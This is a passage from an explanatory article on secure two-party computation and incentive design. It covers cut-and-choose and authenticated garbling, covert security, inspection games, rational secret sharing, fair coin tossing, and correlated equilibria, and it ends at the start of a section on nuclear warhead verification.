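Lindell and Pinkas instead combine the transfer with the check. Bob receives both keys for the circuits he has chosen to open and one key for the others, and Alice can't see which are which. If she offers useless keys for only a few circuits, the other circuits outvote them, and if she does it for many, he will almost certainly open one of them. In shelat and Shen's protocol, Alice has to reveal the random numbers she used in the transfers for the opened circuits, so Bob can check those transfers afterwards.

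A third problem arises when Alice is also supposed to receive a result. She could make one bad circuit in which her result is Bob's first input bit. If Bob sends back her result from every circuit he evaluated, the one from the bad circuit may reveal the bit. He should therefore return only the majority result, but he also has to prove that it came from one of her circuits without showing which one.

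### What replaced it, and where it has come back

*Authenticated Garbling and Efficient Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation* (Wang, Ranellucci and Katz, 2017) describes a way to protect Bob with only one circuit. In ordinary garbling, Alice knows which row of a table corresponds to which real values. If she spoils one row and Bob stops, she learns that his data led him there. In the paper's method, a random bit disguises the value on each wire, and each party holds only a share of that bit, so neither knows it. Alice can still spoil a row, but she can't tell which real values lead to it, so Bob can stop as soon as he finds an error without revealing anything about his data.

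She might also try to change a row so that it gives the wrong result without causing an error. To prevent this, her share of each disguised result carries a tag that she can't forge, and Bob checks it when he unlocks the row. The parties produce the random shares and tags in a preparatory phase, before they know their inputs or which function they will compute.

Wang and colleagues compared their protocol with the best alternatives on the same type of Amazon server. In every protocol, cheating had at most a 2^(−40) chance of succeeding. The times below are in milliseconds and exclude about 20 milliseconds of initial set-up for a single run. SHA-256 is a standard hash function.

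| Method | AES, single run | AES, per run over 1,024 runs | SHA-256, single run | SHA-256, per run over 1,024 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | 42 | 6.4 | 434 | 56.4 |
| Authenticated garbling | 16.6 | 6.7 | 157 | 84.8 |

Authenticated garbling was clearly faster for single runs. For large batches, cut-and-choose was still slightly faster on AES and much faster on SHA-256, but the parties had to know the function before preparing. Both were slower than plain garbling, which took 2.1 milliseconds for AES but doesn't protect against a malicious party. Cut-and-choose had also become much faster since an implementation of Lindell and Pinkas's 2007 protocol took between 18 and 40 minutes for one AES encryption, partly because computers had improved.

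Later improvements removed most of the remaining overhead. Wang (2018), in *A New Paradigm for Practical Maliciously Secure Multi-Party Computation*, reports that after the preparatory phase, an improved version of authenticated garbling is about as efficient as the best protocols that assume both parties follow the rules. Heath (2025) teaches authenticated garbling in lecture notes at the University of Illinois as the way to protect garbled circuits against malicious parties.

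Cut-and-choose has since come back into partial use in designs for Bitcoin bridges, which let people use bitcoins on other blockchains. Bitcoin's scripting language is too limited to check the complicated proofs that bridges rely on. In designs from the BitVM family, the bridge operator garbles a circuit that checks such a proof and gives it to a challenger. If the operator later makes a false claim, the challenger can evaluate the circuit to learn a secret, then publish it to block the payout. According to *Garbled circuits and BitVM3*, a forum post from June 2025, garbled circuits make this kind of checking more than 1,000 times as efficient as in the previous design.

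The challenger still has to know that the operator garbled the right circuit. Opening the circuit to check it would reveal the secret in advance, so the operator can make several copies and let the challenger open some of them. *SoK*, a survey of these designs (Chen, 2025), lists cut-and-choose as one of three options, alongside zero-knowledge proofs and fraud proofs on Bitcoin. BitVM developer Robin Linus said the company Citrea was exploring cut-and-choose (Blockworks, 2025). He called it "nicely simple" but noted that it needs more communication and storage.

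Linus's own design was meant to avoid the extra copies by using the same circuit that had been checked. The challenger would check a circuit openly, and the operator would then disguise it again before use. But Linus's *BitVM3* manuscript (2025) now carries a retraction notice because other researchers broke the scheme.

Cut-and-choose remains an option in 2026, but on Bitcoin the operator has to publish input keys for the circuits that the challenger evaluates, and every byte on the blockchain costs money. Much of the current work therefore aims to reduce how much the operator publishes.

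## Cheaters who fear being caught: covert security and random audits

Cut-and-choose needs 40 or more garbled circuits to reduce Alice's chance of successfully cheating Bob to about one in a trillion. But if Alice runs a bakery and depends on her reputation, a 50% chance of being caught may be enough to stop her. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduces a model of a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat in any way, but only if the chance of being caught is low enough. Aumann and Lindell think this describes many companies and diplomats, as well as candidates for president of a country club.

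### A guaranteed chance of detection

In this model, a protocol guarantees only that if Alice cheats, Bob catches her with probability at least e, called the deterrence factor. If he doesn't catch her, she may learn all his data or choose the result he gets.

In the simplest version, Alice garbles s circuits, and Bob opens all but one and evaluates the last. As with the banknotes that a bank signs unread, a single bad circuit gets through with probability 1/s, so

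e = 1 − 1/s.

Two circuits give a deterrence factor of 1/2, and ten give 9/10. With two circuits, the weakest form of the guarantee takes about twice the work and bandwidth of plain garbling.

This requires many circuits if Bob wants to be nearly certain of catching Alice. In Lindell's later method, Bob is protected if at least one of the circuits he evaluates is good. The deterrence factor with s circuits is then 1 − 2^(−(s − 1)), so each extra circuit halves Alice's chance of cheating undetected.

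| Deterrence factor | Circuits, opening all but one | Circuits, Lindell's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 1 − 2^(−40) | About 1.1 trillion | About 40 |

Lindell's method also needs its second, smaller computation, so the simple version still makes sense when a modest deterrence factor is enough.

Aumann and Lindell give three definitions of covert security, in increasing order of strength. Under the weakest, Alice may learn something about Bob's data before she decides whether to cheat, so she can cheat only when it is worth the risk. Under the middle one, she must decide before learning anything about his data, but she may learn it even if he catches her. Under the strongest, she learns nothing about his data if he catches her.

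### When cheating pays

Suppose Alice gains G if she cheats undetected and loses L if Bob catches her, compared with being honest. Cheating then pays on average only when

(1 − e)G > eL,

which is the same as e < G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 90, the threshold is 0.1. At that point she expects to gain 0.9 × 10 = 9 and to lose 0.1 × 90 = 9, so any higher deterrence factor makes honesty the better choice.

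The same calculation applies to the supplier of sterile dressings. If it puts cheap dressings in one box out of 100 and the buyer opens ten at random, the buyer has a 10% chance of finding the bad box. Suppose the supplier gains $10 per bad box if the buyer finds none, and has a net loss of $90 if the buyer finds any. With one bad box, it breaks even on average. With two, it could gain $20, but the chance of being caught rises to 19%, and it loses about $1 on average. In this example, a penalty large enough to deter the smallest fraud also deters larger ones.

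If Alice keeps what she gained even when Bob catches her, as the middle definition allows, she expects G − eL from cheating, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 10/90, or about 0.11. The difference is small here, but if G were larger than L, cheating would leave her better off even if Bob caught her every time.

### Proving it to everyone else

How much Alice loses by being caught depends on who finds out. If Bob opens a bad circuit, he knows that Alice cheated, but he can't prove it to anyone else because he could have invented the whole record. *Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) notes that this problem matters most when a powerful company deals with an ordinary citizen.

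Suppose Alice would gain 10 by cheating undetected, but would lose 3 if only Bob found out and 90 if the whole town did. If Bob can't prove she cheated, the chance of catching her, e, has to exceed 10/13, or about 0.77, to deter her, which takes five circuits in the simple version. If he can prove it to the town, two circuits are more than enough.

Asharov and Orlandi therefore add a certificate that Bob can publish when he catches Alice. Anyone can check it, and nobody can produce one against an honest party. It also has to keep Bob's data secret, because otherwise exposing Alice would reveal what the protocol was meant to protect.

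Even if Alice signs every message she sends, Bob may suspect her of cheating without being able to prove it. In Blum's map protocol, for example, a bluffing Alice has prepared only for the route question. If Bob asks for the map, she has no reason to sign a wrong answer, so she stops responding and blames her internet connection.

The solution is to hide from Alice which question Bob chooses. She puts her answers to both questions into an oblivious transfer, and Bob receives one of them. She can still refuse to go ahead, but she has to decide without knowing whether he would catch her.

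Asharov and Orlandi use a *signed* oblivious transfer, in which Bob receives the answer along with Alice's signature on both the question and the answer. If Alice signed only the answer, she could offer the route in reply to either question. If Bob then asked for the map, he would get the route, and his record would look like an honest reply to the other question. Bob must also know that both replies carry valid signatures, although he sees only one. Otherwise, Alice could sign only the answer she is willing to show.

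Signed transfers and a few extra signatures let garbled-circuit protocols produce public proof of cheating with almost no extra overhead. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (Kolesnikov and Malozemoff, 2015) made the transfers more efficient by producing large numbers of them from a few computationally heavy operations.

*Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, by Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, extended the idea beyond garbled circuits. Many other protocols use the parties' private data from the start, so opening a run would reveal it. Alice instead splits her data among m imaginary parties that she simulates, and Bob does the same. Bob secretly obtains everything he needs to recompute the messages of t of Alice's imaginary parties. If Alice cheats, at least one of her imaginary parties has to misbehave, so Bob catches her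 with probability at least t/m. As long as t is smaller than m, he has too few pieces to recover her data.

### Deposits instead of reputation

A certificate won't worry someone who can discard an online identity and return under a new name. In *Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues), each party therefore hands a deposit to a judge before the protocol starts. The judge destroys a cheater's deposit and returns the honest parties' deposits.

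The judge can be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money according to fixed rules. Each step it runs costs a fee, so having it repeat the whole protocol would be far too expensive. Faust and colleagues have the parties sign commitments to their intermediate states, so the judge needs to recompute only one message. The parties can narrow a dispute further by comparing their records at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of the half containing their first disagreement, and so on. About 13 comparisons are enough to find a single disputed gate among the 6,800 in the AES circuit.

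If the deposit is all that Alice can lose, it has to be at least G(1 − e)/e. For a gain of 10, she must deposit 10 when e is 1/2, but 90 when e is 0.1. Less checking therefore requires larger deposits, which may keep out honest people who can't afford them.

### When audits cost money

So far, Bob has made every check the protocol requires. But checking takes effort, and a buyer who trusts the supplier would rather not open any boxes. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

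Suppose the buyer decides separately for each box whether to open it, and the supplier decides whether to fill it with cheap dressings. Opening a box costs the buyer 2, and missing a bad one costs the buyer 40. The supplier gains 10 from a bad box the buyer misses and loses 90 if the buyer finds it.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the buyer opens every box, the supplier stops cheating, and the buyer can then save money by opening none. The supplier then starts cheating again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

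- If the buyer opens a share q of the boxes, the supplier is indifferent when (1 − q) × 10 = q × 90, so q is 10%.
- If a share p of the boxes is bad, the buyer is indifferent when the 2 it costs to open a box equals the expected damage of 40p, so p is 5%.

The audit rate depends only on the supplier's payoffs and the violation rate only on the buyer's, which has odd consequences:

| Change | Boxes opened | Bad boxes |
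|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% |
| Supplier loses 190 instead of 90 | 5% | 5% |
| Supplier gains 20 instead of 10 | 18% | 5% |
| Opening a box costs 1 instead of 2 | 10% | 2.5% |
| A missed bad box costs the buyer 80 instead of 40 | 10% | 2.5% |

A heavier penalty halves the number of audits but doesn't change the number of violations. The penalty deters the supplier at first. The buyer then finds fewer bad boxes and so opens fewer boxes, until cheating is worthwhile again.

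Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derives this result for police and speeding drivers. He uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating the police like the weather, as if their probability of being out did not depend on what drivers do. In his model, rewarding people for obeying the law has the same effect as punishing them for breaking it, because the police again enforce the law less. Tsebelis (1990) argues that under a wide variety of conditions, penalties have no effect on crime. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) reply that the result holds in some cases but not others.

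The mixed equilibrium assumes that neither side can commit itself first. Suppose instead that the buyer credibly commits to opening slightly more than 10% of the boxes and announces this to the supplier. The supplier then does best by never cheating, and audits cost the buyer about 0.2 per box. In the mixed equilibrium, the buyer loses an average of 2 per box, whether by opening boxes or by missing bad ones, so commitment reduces its losses by about 90%. With commitment, heavier penalties also help the buyer, because it can prevent all cheating with fewer audits. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this inspector leadership.

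Leadership works less well if the inspector has a limited number of visits and the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) gives formulas for this case. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use within three months, and a factory gains 10 from a single undetected violation but loses 90 if caught. The inspector should visit in the first month with probability 1/12. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/11 in the second month and to 1 in the third. The inspector therefore saves the visit for the last month five times out of six. If the inspector commits to a schedule like this, the factory obeys the rules as long as a visit remains, but after the visit it can cheat freely.

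### Checkers who never find anything

A buyer who has promised to open 10% of the boxes but never finds a bad one will be tempted to quietly break the promise. On blockchains, where strangers check each other's work for money, this is called the verifier's dilemma. In July 2015 it contributed to a split in the Bitcoin network, when miners built on blocks they hadn't fully checked. *It Takes Two* (2024) formalizes the dilemma with a theorem that no system of rewards has an equilibrium in which the prover and the verifier are both certain to be honest. If no prover ever cheats, the verifier never earns a reward for catching cheats, so it saves money by not checking.

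*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) considers how to keep checkers alert in TrueBit, a market where strangers carry out computations for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Checkers who are paid simply to check can take the money and approve everything, and those who are paid only for errors they find have no reason to look if they expect to find none. TrueBit therefore plants errors by occasionally requiring a solver to submit a wrong answer. It pays the solver for doing so and would penalize a correct answer. A checker who finds the error gets a large prize.

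If a check costs 2 and the prize is 40, the checker breaks even when 5% of the answers are wrong. The rate is the same as in the inspection game, but here the errors can be harmless planted ones. With a prize of 2,000, one planted error in 1,000 tasks is enough for the checker to break even.

Large prizes attract their own cheats, and Teutsch and Reitwießner call them the "Achilles' heel" of the system. A solver could tell a friend that an answer is deliberately wrong, or people might look for signs of a planted error without doing the computation. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) adds that if only certain participants, such as the foundation behind a blockchain, plant errors, checkers may watch only those participants. Somebody also has to cover the deposits lost on deliberate mistakes. An alternative is to hide small rewards, called "Easter eggs", in correct work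 so that a checker can find them only by checking properly. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar "capture-the-flag" method to keep the people who check AI training from getting lazy.

### Where deterrence fails

Deterrence can fail when the prize is too big. With e at 0.9 and L at 90, cheating is worthwhile for anyone who stands to gain more than 810. Raising e to 0.99 only raises that limit to 8,910. Von Stengel gives the example of a state that diverts nuclear material in several small thefts, the last of which gives it enough for a bomb. In his model the penalty grows in proportion to the prize, so the inspector can use the same schedule whatever is at stake, but real penalties have a ceiling, especially between states. If one success is worth more than any possible punishment, the verifier needs the near-certain detection that covert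 security was meant to make unnecessary.

The cheater may also be unable to pay. If a court can fine the supplier 90 but the supplier owns only 20, the buyer has to detect cheating a third of the time instead of a tenth. A firm about to go bankrupt has even less to lose. Deposits solve this only if they are large enough.

False alarms weaken deterrence because honest people get punished as well. If an honest party faces a false accusation with probability a, honesty costs it aL on average, and cheating is unprofitable only when

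(1 − e)G < (e − a)L.

In the example with e = 0.1 and G = 10, a false alarm rate of 5% raises the necessary penalty from 90 to 180. An honest party then loses 9 on average each time, almost as much as a successful cheat would gain, and might reasonably refuse to take part. If the false alarm rate a is as high as e, no penalty can deter cheating.

Aumann and Lindell require that the chance of accusing an honest party be negligible. But their basic definition may count stopping halfway as cheating, so a computer crash could make an honest party look guilty. They suggest that each party save its data and random numbers to disk so that it can resume where it stopped. They also offer a stricter definition under which a crash never counts as cheating, but meeting it required a stronger form of oblivious transfer, for which nobody had a highly efficient protocol in 2007.

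## Joint computation by self-interested parties: hidden rounds and private instructions

In a garbled-circuit protocol, Bob evaluates the circuit and learns the result before Alice does. If he then disconnects, she gets nothing. Checking the circuits doesn't prevent this, because Bob hasn't sent anything false.

*Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates the problem with a buried pot of gold. The owner has left Alice and Bob a note each. The two notes together give the location, but either note alone gives no information about it. If Alice reads hers out first, Bob can keep his to himself and dig up the gold. They could take turns reading out one digit at a time, but then whoever hears the other's last digit first can stop without reading out their own.

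### Some message always matters

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that two parties can't completely avoid this problem even when they only want to toss a coin by telephone. Both should get the same result, and neither should be able to influence it.

Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin using a protocol with r rounds, in each of which Alice sends a message and Bob replies. If one of them hangs up early, the other still has to announce a result, because otherwise either party could veto a toss they didn't like. So at every point each party has a default result that they would announce if the other hung up then.

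Before the first message, the two defaults are independent, so if both are fair, they match half the time. After the last message, they always match. The chance of a match therefore rises by 1/2 over 2r messages, so at least one message must raise it by 1/(4r) or more.

Suppose Alice sends that message and wants heads. She knows her own default before she sends it. If it is heads, she sends the message and then hangs up, which leaves Bob with a new default that tends to match hers. If it is tails, she hangs up at once, and Bob announces his older default, which is less closely tied to hers. Bob's result now leans towards heads. (For some protocols, the same trick works only for tails.)

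Cleve shows that if the parties' results match with probability 1/2 + ε, one of them can shift the other's chance of heads or tails by at least

ε/(4r + 1).

If the results always match, ε is 1/2 and the shift is at least 1/(8r + 2), which is about 1.2 percentage points with ten rounds and 0.12 with a hundred. Stronger encryption doesn't help, because the cheater only has to run the honest program and choose when to stop.

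Adding rounds reduces how much a party can bias the result by quitting. Cleve describes a protocol in which Bob first commits to r random bits. In each round Alice sends a bit and Bob opens his next commitment, and the two bits give one coin toss. The majority of the tosses decides the result. If Bob refuses to open a commitment, Alice replaces his remaining bits with random ones, so quitting lets him avoid only one bad toss. With 101 tosses, a single toss decides the majority about 8% of the time.

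Bob's influence in this protocol shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. Beimel, Omri and Orlov report in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that nobody improved on this for more than two decades. Cryptographers have since found two-party protocols that come close to Cleve's limit. The limit also applies to larger groups if at least half of the members may be cheating together.

A protocol has complete fairness if either both parties learn the result or neither does. If two parties could compute every function this way, they could toss a fair coin by each entering a random bit and checking whether the bits match. Cleve's theorem rules out such a coin toss, so complete fairness is not possible for every function.

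*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* showed in 2008 that some nontrivial functions can be computed with complete fairness, although cryptographers had assumed for years that only trivial ones could. The two bakers' question, whether both want to merge, is one of these functions. Asharov's *Towards Characterizing Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* shows that there are many more. For functions without a completely fair protocol, Alice needs some other reason to expect Bob not to quit early.

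### Hiding the round that counts

One solution is to hide which round carries the real information. This idea first appeared in work on secret sharing, a method published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979. To share a number between two people, a dealer draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person one point on the line. The two points together determine the line, but either point alone is consistent with every possible secret. For larger groups, the dealer uses a curve that takes more points to determine.

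Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, asked what happens if the people holding shares of a secret are selfish. They assumed that everyone wants above all to learn the secret, and after that wants as few others as possible to learn it. They also assumed that everyone sends their shares at the same time, so Alice's share can't affect what Bob sends and can only help him learn the secret. The same is true of Bob's share, so neither sends anything.

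Adding more rounds doesn't help if everybody knows which one is last. Nobody has a reason to send anything useful in the last round, so nobody has a reason to do so in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague prove that under their assumptions, no protocol with a commonly known limit on its length can work.

Let H be a player's payoff if only that player learns the secret, M the payoff if everybody learns it, and Z the payoff if nobody does. Suppose H = 10, M = 6 and Z = 0.

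Halpern and Teague's solution for three players uses coin tosses. In a first version, each player tosses a coin and sends their share if it lands heads. A player who gets heads but withholds the share learns the secret alone only if the other two also get heads (probability 1/4). Otherwise the others notice and stop for good. Withholding is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 6 for honesty. But if exactly two coins land heads, the player with tails receives both shares and learns the secret alone without cheating.

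In the final version, the players first learn whether the number of heads is odd, without seeing each other's coins. If it is odd, those with heads send their shares, so either all three do or only one does. A player with heads can't tell which, and with fair coins the two cases are equally likely. Withholding is now worth 5, which is still less than 6. On average, it takes eight attempts for all three coins to land heads. The dealer issues fresh shares for each new attempt.

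Halpern and Teague claimed that two players could never do this. Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, found that the proof assumed the dealer only ever hands out shares of the real secret. Without that restriction, a simpler protocol works for two or more players:

1. With probability b, the dealer shares the real secret. Otherwise, the dealer shares a fake one that the players will recognize as fake once they combine their shares. If the gold is in one of 100 numbered fields, a fake could be any number from 101 to 200.
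2. Alice and Bob send each other their shares at the same moment. Neither can tell from their own share whether the round is real.
3. If the shares give a possible secret, they stop. If they give a fake, the dealer starts a new round.
4. If one of them fails to send a share, the other never sends anything again.

If Alice withholds her share, she learns the secret alone with probability b and otherwise never learns it. If she stays, she gets M in the end. Staying is best when

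bH + (1 − b)Z < M,

which is the same as b < (M − Z)/(H − Z). With payoffs of 10, 6 and 0, b has to be below 0.6. At b = 0.5, quitting is worth 5 and staying is worth 6.

Alice doesn't gain by waiting a few rounds before she quits. If the real round comes before then, she gets M, and if it doesn't, she faces the same choice as at the start. The condition for deterring her is the same as for a covert cheater, with fake rounds taking the place of successful inspections.

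The first real round is number k with probability (1 − b)^(k−1) × b, so the average number of rounds is 1/b. At b = 0.5, that is two rounds, and the chance of needing more than 20 is about one in a million. The wait grows with the value of learning the secret alone:

| Payoff for learning alone (H), with M = 6 and Z = 0 | b must be below | Average rounds, more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
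| 20 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 167 |

If Alice and Bob both stay silent from the start, that is also an equilibrium, because neither would gain by being the only one to send a share. But then neither learns the secret. Gordon and Katz show that when every player present is needed to recover the secret, nobody prefers another equilibrium to the honest one.

A dealer who has to issue new shares every round is inconvenient, and could tell everybody the secret instead. Gordon and Katz therefore let the dealer leave after handing out one set of signed shares. At the start of each round, the players enter these shares into a secure computation, which checks the signatures and gives them fresh shares of either the real secret or a fake. This takes much more computing, but the players don't have to rely on the dealer to stay.

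### Two parties with private data

Often there is no dealer at all, only two parties who want to compute something from their own data. On an ordinary network, they also can't send messages at exactly the same moment. Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players* (2012), adapt the hidden round to this case:

1. Alice and Bob enter their data into a secure computation, which secretly picks the first real round. Each round has probability p of being the one, if it hasn't come already.
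2. The computation prepares a value for each party in every round. From the first real round onwards, this is the correct result. Before that, it is a random fake.
3. It splits each value into two shares and gives one to each party, with tags that reveal any tampering.
4. In each round, Bob sends the share that completes Alice's value, and then she sends the share that completes his.
5. If one of them quits, the other uses the last value they received.

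Alice always learns her value first, so only she might gain by quitting. But she gains only if she quits in the first real round, since after that Bob has the result too.

These fakes have to be plausible, unlike the field numbers above 100. Groce and Katz draw them from the guesses that a party would make if the other refused to take part, adjusted so that every possible result sometimes appears. Let q be the smallest probability that the fakes give to any result. When Alice sees a value, the chance that the real round has just arrived is then at most p/q. If it has, quitting gives her at most H. If it hasn't, she can only guess, which is worth at most u on average. She therefore has no reason to quit as long as

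p < q(M − u)/(H − u).

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random bit and want to know whether the bits match. Each gets 1 for being the only one who is right, 1/2 if both are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −1 for being the only one who is wrong. If they both guess, the four outcomes are equally likely, so u is 1/8. With q at 1/2, p has to be below 3/14, or about 0.21. If p is 0.2, the real result arrives after five rounds on average.

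Groce and Katz proved that two parties can, under certain conditions, replace a trusted go-between who would compute the result and tell them both with a protocol that neither gains by quitting. This is possible if, with the go-between, each party would do strictly better by taking part honestly than by quitting and guessing the result. The protocol gives the correct result except with negligible probability. The theorem assumes that secure two-party computation is possible, that the parties can't break the cryptography, and that the designer knows their payoffs and how likely the various inputs are. It also covers parties who might lie about their data, provided that neither would gain by lying to the go-between.

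An earlier paper by Asharov, Canetti and Hazay seemed to show that this was impossible. But in its example, guessing was worth 0, the same as both parties being right, so the parties had no reason to compute anything, even with a perfectly trustworthy go-between.

The protocol runs for a fixed number of rounds, which Halpern and Teague's theorem seems to rule out. But with p at 0.2, the chance that the real result hasn't arrived after 100 rounds is about one in five billion. If it hasn't, Alice could gain by quitting in the last round, but Groce and Katz use a definition of equilibrium that ignores such a small expected gain.

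All this assumes that Bob is selfish. If he might quit out of spite or for unknown reasons, Gordon and Katz (2008) offer a weaker guarantee in *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*. They call a protocol partially fair if it is hard to tell apart from one in which a trusted go-between gives both parties the result. The designer sets a limit on how well any test can tell the two apart. If the limit is 1%, no test has an advantage of more than about one percentage point, whatever the cheater does.

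Gordon and Katz prove that partial fairness is possible for any function where at least one party has a fairly small number of possible inputs or outputs. Here, "fairly small" means that the number grows at most polynomially with the security parameter, which sets the strength of the encryption. Gordon (2010), in *On Fairness in Secure Computation*, shows that partial fairness is impossible for some functions outside this class.

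The formula for p helps show why the number of possible results matters. With two possible results, a fake matches the real one about half the time, so Alice learns little from seeing the right value. With a million possible results, q is at most one in a million, and the formula guarantees her cooperation only if the real result takes, on average, more than a million rounds to arrive.

### What the designer has to know

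To choose b, the dealer needs some idea of what the secret is worth to each player. With b at 0.1 and the other payoffs as before, Alice will quit if learning the secret alone is worth more than 60 to her. Whatever b the dealer picks, some value of H is high enough to make her quit. Asharov and Lindell proved in 2009 that no two-player protocol for rational secret sharing works for every possible set of payoffs.

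The dealer doesn't need exact figures, however. If H is certainly below 100, setting b just under 0.06 is safe, though the protocol then takes about 17 rounds instead of two. Asharov and Lindell also found a protocol for three or more players that doesn't depend on their payoffs. In *Rational Protocol Design*, Garay, Katz and colleagues model the contest as a game between a protocol's designer and an outside attacker, and most of their results need only limits on what the attacker could gain.

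A player who can recognize the real result is harder to deal with. Suppose the secret is a password and Alice learns each value before Bob does. She can try every value on the website and quit as soon as one works, however plausible the fakes are. Gordon and Katz's 2006 protocol avoids this by having both players send at the same moment, so by the time Alice recognizes the secret, Bob has it too. Short deadlines might also help when a test takes too long to finish between two messages, such as digging up a field, but Alice would still have time to try a password.

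Requiring simultaneous messages is a strong assumption. If Alice and Bob can each wait for the other's share before sending their own, both will wait. Halpern and Teague believed that rational secret sharing was impossible on a network with no limit on how long messages take. Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache later gave protocols that work on such networks without simultaneous messages, in *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*. Garay and colleagues still criticize earlier rational protocols for assuming ideal communication channels, and argue that these protocols would fail if a real broadcast protocol replaced the ideal one.

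The basic model may also be too pessimistic about people. It suits heirs looking for a pot of gold, which is worth less to each of them if they have to share it, but colleagues who recover a lost file may be happy for everybody to have it. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) assumes that a small minority of the players follow the rules. Under that assumption, a two-round protocol over an ordinary broadcast channel lets everybody learn the secret with high probability.

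### Instructions that only one player sees

Hidden rounds keep players honest by hiding *when* the information arrives. It can also help to hide what the *other* player has been told to do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. In the table, Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
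| Alice goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Alice should go straight if she expects Bob to swerve, and swerve if she expects him to go straight. This gives two equilibria, each of which favours one driver. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver independently swerves with probability s. Swerving is then worth 6s + 2(1 − s) and going straight is worth 7s. These are equal when s is 2/3, so each driver gets 14/3, or about 4.67, on average, and they crash one time in nine.

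They could avoid crashes by tossing a coin in public to decide who swerves, but then each would get only 4.5 on average. A mediator could instead pick one of three outcomes with equal probability (both swerve, only Alice swerves, or only Bob swerves) and privately tell each driver only their own move. If both obey, each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average.

The mediator has no power to enforce the instructions, but obeying is in Alice's interest:

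- If the mediator tells her to go straight, she knows that Bob's instruction is to swerve. She gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving.
- If the mediator tells her to swerve, Bob is equally likely to have either instruction. She gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by going straight.

The economist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. Each player's instruction must stay private, because if Alice learned that the mediator had told both of them to swerve, she would go straight and get the payoff of 7.

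The mediator can even have both drivers swerve half the time and split the rest equally between the other two outcomes. Each driver then gets 5.25 on average. But a driver told to swerve is indifferent between obeying and disobeying, so this is the highest equal payoff the mediator can give them.

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), replace the mediator with a protocol between the two players. The protocol needs encryption that lets Bob add a number to an encrypted value without reading it. The instructions are numbers, say 0 for swerve and 1 for straight.

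1. Alice lists the three pairs of instructions in random order, encrypts each instruction separately and sends Bob the list. The encryption includes fresh randomness, so two encrypted zeros look different.
2. Bob picks one pair at random. He disguises the encryption of Alice's instruction so that she can't recognize which pair it came from, and he adds a secret random number to his own instruction. He sends both back.
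3. Alice decrypts them. The first is her instruction. The second is Bob's instruction plus his random number, which tells her nothing, and she sends it to him.
4. Bob subtracts his random number and reads his instruction.

The players could cheat in these steps, for example by encrypting a different list, but simple zero-knowledge proofs prevent this. As in cut-and-choose, Alice fixes the list before Bob selects from it, but here neither of them learns which item he selected.

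Alice still learns her instruction before Bob learns his. If she is told to swerve, she might refuse to send the last message and hope for something better. The protocol deters this with a threat that if either player quits, the other will choose the move that most limits the quitter's payoff. In Chicken, Bob would go straight, so Alice would get at most 2, compared with an average of 4 if she finished the protocol and swerved.

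This threat is believable in Chicken, because Bob gets 7 if he goes straight and Alice swerves. In other games, punishing a quitter may also hurt the punisher, so Alice might quit anyway, expecting Bob not to carry out the threat. The protocol of Dodis and colleagues is an equilibrium only in the basic sense that neither player gains by deviating if the other follows the plan, including its threats. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* gives a variant that uses only believable threats and works for some correlated equilibria. But Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, prove that for some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats.

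## Inspecting nuclear warheads without seeing them

A nuclear warhead, unlike a number, can't be encrypted. Suppose a treaty requires a country, the host, to dismantle some of its warheads, and a foreign inspector comes to check. The host presents a sealed container that it says holds a warhead. If the warhead inside is a fake, the host can keep the real one. But the host won't let the inspector look inside, because the design would help other countries build or counter such weapons. Many people also think the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids sharing the design, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026).

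Treaties between the United States and Russia avoided this problem by verifying missiles and bombers instead of warheads, but that approach doesn't work for warheads in storage.

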